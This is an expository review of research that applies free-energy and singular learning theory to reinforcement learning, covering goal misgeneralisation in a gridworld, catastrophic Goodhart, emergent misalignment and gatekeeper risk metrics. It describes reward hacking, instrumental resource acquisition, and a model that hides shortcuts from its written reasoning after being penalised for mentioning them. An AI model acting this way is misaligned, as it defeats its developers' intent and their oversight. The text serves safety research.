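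They prove that the free energy of a region then has the same leading terms as in supervised learning, $nG_n+\lambda\log n$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Now compare a simple policy with a better but more complex one. Let $\Delta G$ be the extra regret of the simple policy and $\Delta\lambda$ the extra LLC of the complex one. Subtracting one free energy from the other shows that, as in supervised learning, the simple policy has the lower one as long as

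$$\Delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\log n}\,\Delta G$$

Until the number of episodes is large enough to reverse this inequality, the posterior favours the simple policy even though it earns less.

The timing of the switch is less certain than in supervised learning, where the loss is a negative log probability and so has a fixed scale. Rewards have no natural unit. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but doubles $\Delta G$, which roughly halves the number of episodes before the switch. Elliott and colleagues therefore make only qualitative predictions about training with SGD. They expect the agent to pass through a series of plateaus, and its LLC to rise each time its regret suddenly drops.

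### Cheese in the corner

Elliott and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld. A mouse moves up, down, left or right among 11 by 11 open cells and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every extra step. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A convolutional network takes the grid as input and outputs the moves. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

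For the main measurements they trained 25 agents with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$. Apart from the random behaviour at the very start, the agents typically went through three stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
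| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The agent's regret fell quickly between stages while the estimated LLC rose, as the theory predicted. Late in stage 3, the LLC gradually fell although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy.

The order of these LLCs is more reliable than their values. Each estimate is the average extra regret of nearby sampled weights, multiplied by 1,000 in this experiment. An LLC of 329 therefore means that the sampled policies earned about 0.33 less per episode than the trained one, on a scale where a perfect policy earns about 0.86. The sampler moved far from the optimal policy, but the theory defines the LLC by the weights very close to it.

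The figures also allow a rough check on timing. The stage 2 policy reaches randomly placed cheese from 29% of positions, and its regret is about 0.37. With the measured LLCs, the posterior would switch to stage 3 after about 4,600 episodes. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 training steps, each using a batch of episodes. Unless the batches contained only one or two episodes, SGD kept the simpler policy for longer than the posterior would. This discrepancy does not refute the theory, because a smaller reward scale would remove it, but it confirms that the theory does not fix the timing.

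Elliott and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ over twelve combinations. A higher discount factor reduces the regret from taking detours, and agents trained with one took longer to leave stage 1, consistent with the inequality. But smaller differences in reward also weaken gradients, so most theories of learning would predict the same delay. When both $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ were high, agents went straight from stage 1 to stage 3.

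### Goal misgeneralisation

The stage 2 policy resembles a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had shown that if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner and still goes there when the cheese is elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues, who studied similar failures in 2022, suspected that a bias towards simple policies was the cause, and the LLC provides a way to measure that simplicity.

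Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues had argued that even when training data make the intended solution the best one, they can temporarily produce a simpler, misaligned solution. The gridworld is a small example. A designer who wanted a cheese-seeking mouse would have got a corner-seeking one if training had stopped after 2,000 steps.

That designer would have noticed the problem, however, because the corner-seeking mouse misses the cheese in more than 40% of training episodes. The danger is greater when the two policies earn nearly the same training score. Suppose the cheese is in a random cell in only 1% of episodes. The regret gap shrinks to about 0.006, and if the LLCs stay the same, the posterior favours the corner-seeking policy until about 420,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, the gap vanishes and the policy with the lower LLC keeps its advantage however long training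 lasts. This prediction matters most for safety, but the reported LLCs do not test it because they come from runs in which the two policies earned very different rewards.

### Reward hacking and power-seeking

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to two larger problems but measure neither. One is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A reward model trained on human preferences might learn to score longer answers higher, because that rule is simpler than a full account of quality. A language model trained on those scores would then exploit the rule.

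The other is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources or control. Elliott and colleagues suggest that an agent trained in many environments might acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit could be simpler to represent than many tailored policies. But the habit might be more complex than doing the assigned task and stopping, because acquiring resources in an unfamiliar environment takes planning and adaptation. Estimating the LLC for both kinds of agent would be a first test.

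Even in the gridworld, the formula ranks policies that researchers have already identified. Elliott and colleagues found the three stages by looking at many training runs, and they could not have learned from the formula in advance that a corner-seeking policy was a candidate. A language model has far more possible policies, and the most worrying one may be one nobody has thought of.

The main theorem also assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best policy's expected reward from the same start. This holds if actions have fixed consequences and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random. In the earlier example of a safe action that earns $-1$ and a gamble that earns 0 or $-10$, the safe action has the higher expected reward, but the gamble sometimes earns more. Work with people, markets or live websites involves this kind of randomness,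 and Elliott and colleagues say that covering it will require new techniques.

Finally, they have not proved that SGD follows the posterior over policies, and they call the relationship an open challenge. Levine likewise calls it a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

### Goals that depend on training history

A rival account starts from what the agent learned earlier. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents were trained on one goal, and others were then trained on a different one. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

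Most agents chose consistently between objects, although nothing in training had required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and in 90% of the held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and when the two goals shared a feature that agents already preferred, that preference weakened their preference for new features.

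Their model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients, reduces an agent to ten numbers $w$, compared with 4.8 million parameters in the real network. An object with features $\phi$ has the value $\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level and, if $w$ starts at zero, raises the value of another object $\phi'$ to a fraction

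$$\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\mathsf T}\phi}{|S^{\mathsf T}\phi|^2}$$

of that level. For example, suppose $S$ is diagonal, with an entry of 1 for each colour and 2 for each shape, and the goal is a red cross. A black cross then has $4/5$ of the goal's value and a red ring $1/5$, so the agent should prefer the black cross.

Brown and Young fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict the preferences of agents with two stages. It did better than the alternatives they tried. This is a prediction about behaviour outside the training distribution, but a narrow one, because they used one kind of network, one algorithm and one random seed per agent, and chose the relevant features in advance. The matrix $S$ comes from observed behaviour, so the model does not explain why shape matters more than colour. Singular learning theory might explain this if shape-seeking policies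 turned out to have lower LLCs.

The effect of training order is harder to fit into a free-energy account. A posterior based on the episodes from both stages is the same whichever stage comes first, but Brown and Young found that reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The effect was small on average, since a version of their model that ignored the order predicted almost as well, while a version that used only the latest stage did worse. A posterior over the whole training history might therefore predict most preferences in these mazes.

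Another approach is to study which traits training makes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method that measures the pressures that cause these changes during reinforcement learning. One aim is to identify what makes misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. Like the free energy formula, the method is most useful once someone has decided which traits to look for.

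### When reward errors have heavy tails

The KL penalty used in fine-tuning language models is mainly meant to limit the damage from mistakes in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether it does. They write the reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error.

The answer depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose that under the original model the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x\ge1$, and that the highest rewards come from errors. Answers with a reward above 1,000 then occur once in a million times. A fine-tuned model that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise answers as before, raises the average reward by more than 10. Its KL divergence from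 the original model is about

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\log0.99\approx0.082$$

If the high rewards are even rarer and larger, the average reward can rise just as much while the divergence approaches zero. The true value of the answers hardly changes, because the model behaves as before almost all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the reward were Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the same divergence could raise its average by at most $0.41\sigma$.

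Heavy-tailed rewards also undermine the free-energy description of fine-tuning. The formula for the optimal model contains the normalising factor $Z=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta}]$, an average over the original model's answers. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every penalty strength $\beta$. The variational free energy then has no minimum, so it cannot predict where training will end. A real language model with limited output length can write only finitely many texts, so $Z$ is finite in practice, but a few texts with extreme rewards could still make up most of it.

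Discarding all answers below a reward threshold, instead of using a KL penalty, does not solve the problem. If the errors in the reward are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, the average true value of the remaining answers falls back to that of the original model as the threshold rises. But if the errors are independent and light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit.

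The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked fairly safe in this respect. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat, and mostly found that rewards were roughly normally distributed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. But they expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality, and future reward models could have heavier tails. They note that policies with high reward and almost no divergence are only one possible result of training, so the objective alone does not determine whether the problem will occur. They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward as a safeguard.

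A model can also meet a known objective in a way its developers did not intend. For example, if they penalise it for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to keep taking the shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 for a model fine-tuned to write insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect develops during training, using data such as risky financial advice.

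In most cases, misalignment on unrelated questions grew as the training loss fell. Zhang and colleagues then tried different learning-rate schedules in one type of fine-tuning to see whether any run would reach an equally low loss with much better behaviour, which would have suggested a separate, narrower solution. They found no clear example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked the models more questions. The runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment.

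Further training replaced the unintended policy with the intended one in the gridworld, but made the broader behaviour worse in these experiments. A free-energy account can fit both results after the fact, because it allows either the intended or the unintended solution to have the lower free energy.

To predict emergent misalignment with such an account, researchers would first have had to identify the right candidate solutions. For training on harmful financial advice, these include a model that gives bad advice only about finance and one that gives bad advice about everything. Researchers would then have needed each solution's training loss and LLC, and a reason to think that SGD would favour the same solution as the posterior. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one. An explanation based on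 simplicity would lead us to expect this, but the finding came after the effect was discovered.

The original model matters too. Before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity on a question predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned its later answers were. If a prior represents the starting model, the free energy formula puts that model's effect into a term that does not grow with the data. With 5,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 8.5, so an LLC difference of 1 adds only about 8.5 to the free energy, and the neglected term could easily be larger. A useful forecast for fine-tuning would have to calculate that term.

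### Free energy as a measure of risk

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses free energy to assess the risk of what an agent is about to do, rather than to predict what training will produce. A separate program called a gatekeeper makes this assessment and can take over from the agent when the risk is too high.

The people affected first say how desirable different outcomes are. If an outcome has loss $\ell$, the gatekeeper gives it a preferred probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\ell}$, so a larger $\beta$ means less tolerance for bad outcomes. For example, if the worst outcome has a loss of 1, the best has a loss of 0, and people consider the worst a thousandth as desirable, then $\beta=\log1000\approx6.9$. The gatekeeper simulates the agent's plan and calculates a free energy $\mathcal G$ for each future step. It then adds these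 up, giving later steps less weight:

$$\text{cumulative risk}=\sum_k\gamma^k\,\mathcal G_{t+k}$$

The agent does not see the gatekeeper's preferences, which Walters and colleagues intend as a protection against reward hacking.

The risk measure has two versions that treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Expected free energy, which is used in active inference, subtracts the information a plan would provide, so exploring lowers the measured risk. The free energy of the future adds the same term, so exploring raises it. Walters and colleagues recommend the second version for safety-critical uses. A designer has to decide whether exploring counts as a risk, because the principle of minimising free energy does not determine this.

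A highway simulation tested gatekeepers on self-driving cars, with a loss based on speed, collisions and defensive driving. Every five time steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and combined its estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers. Safety improved as more cars had gatekeepers, and even a few cars with gatekeepers benefited the traffic around them.

In the simulated futures, the gatekeepers had full information about the traffic, which they would not have on real roads. The cars also followed known driving policies, so the gatekeepers could calculate what each one would do. A gatekeeper for a language-model agent would need a forecast of how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations, and if that forecast were wrong, a free-energy score based on it could rate a dangerous plan as safe.
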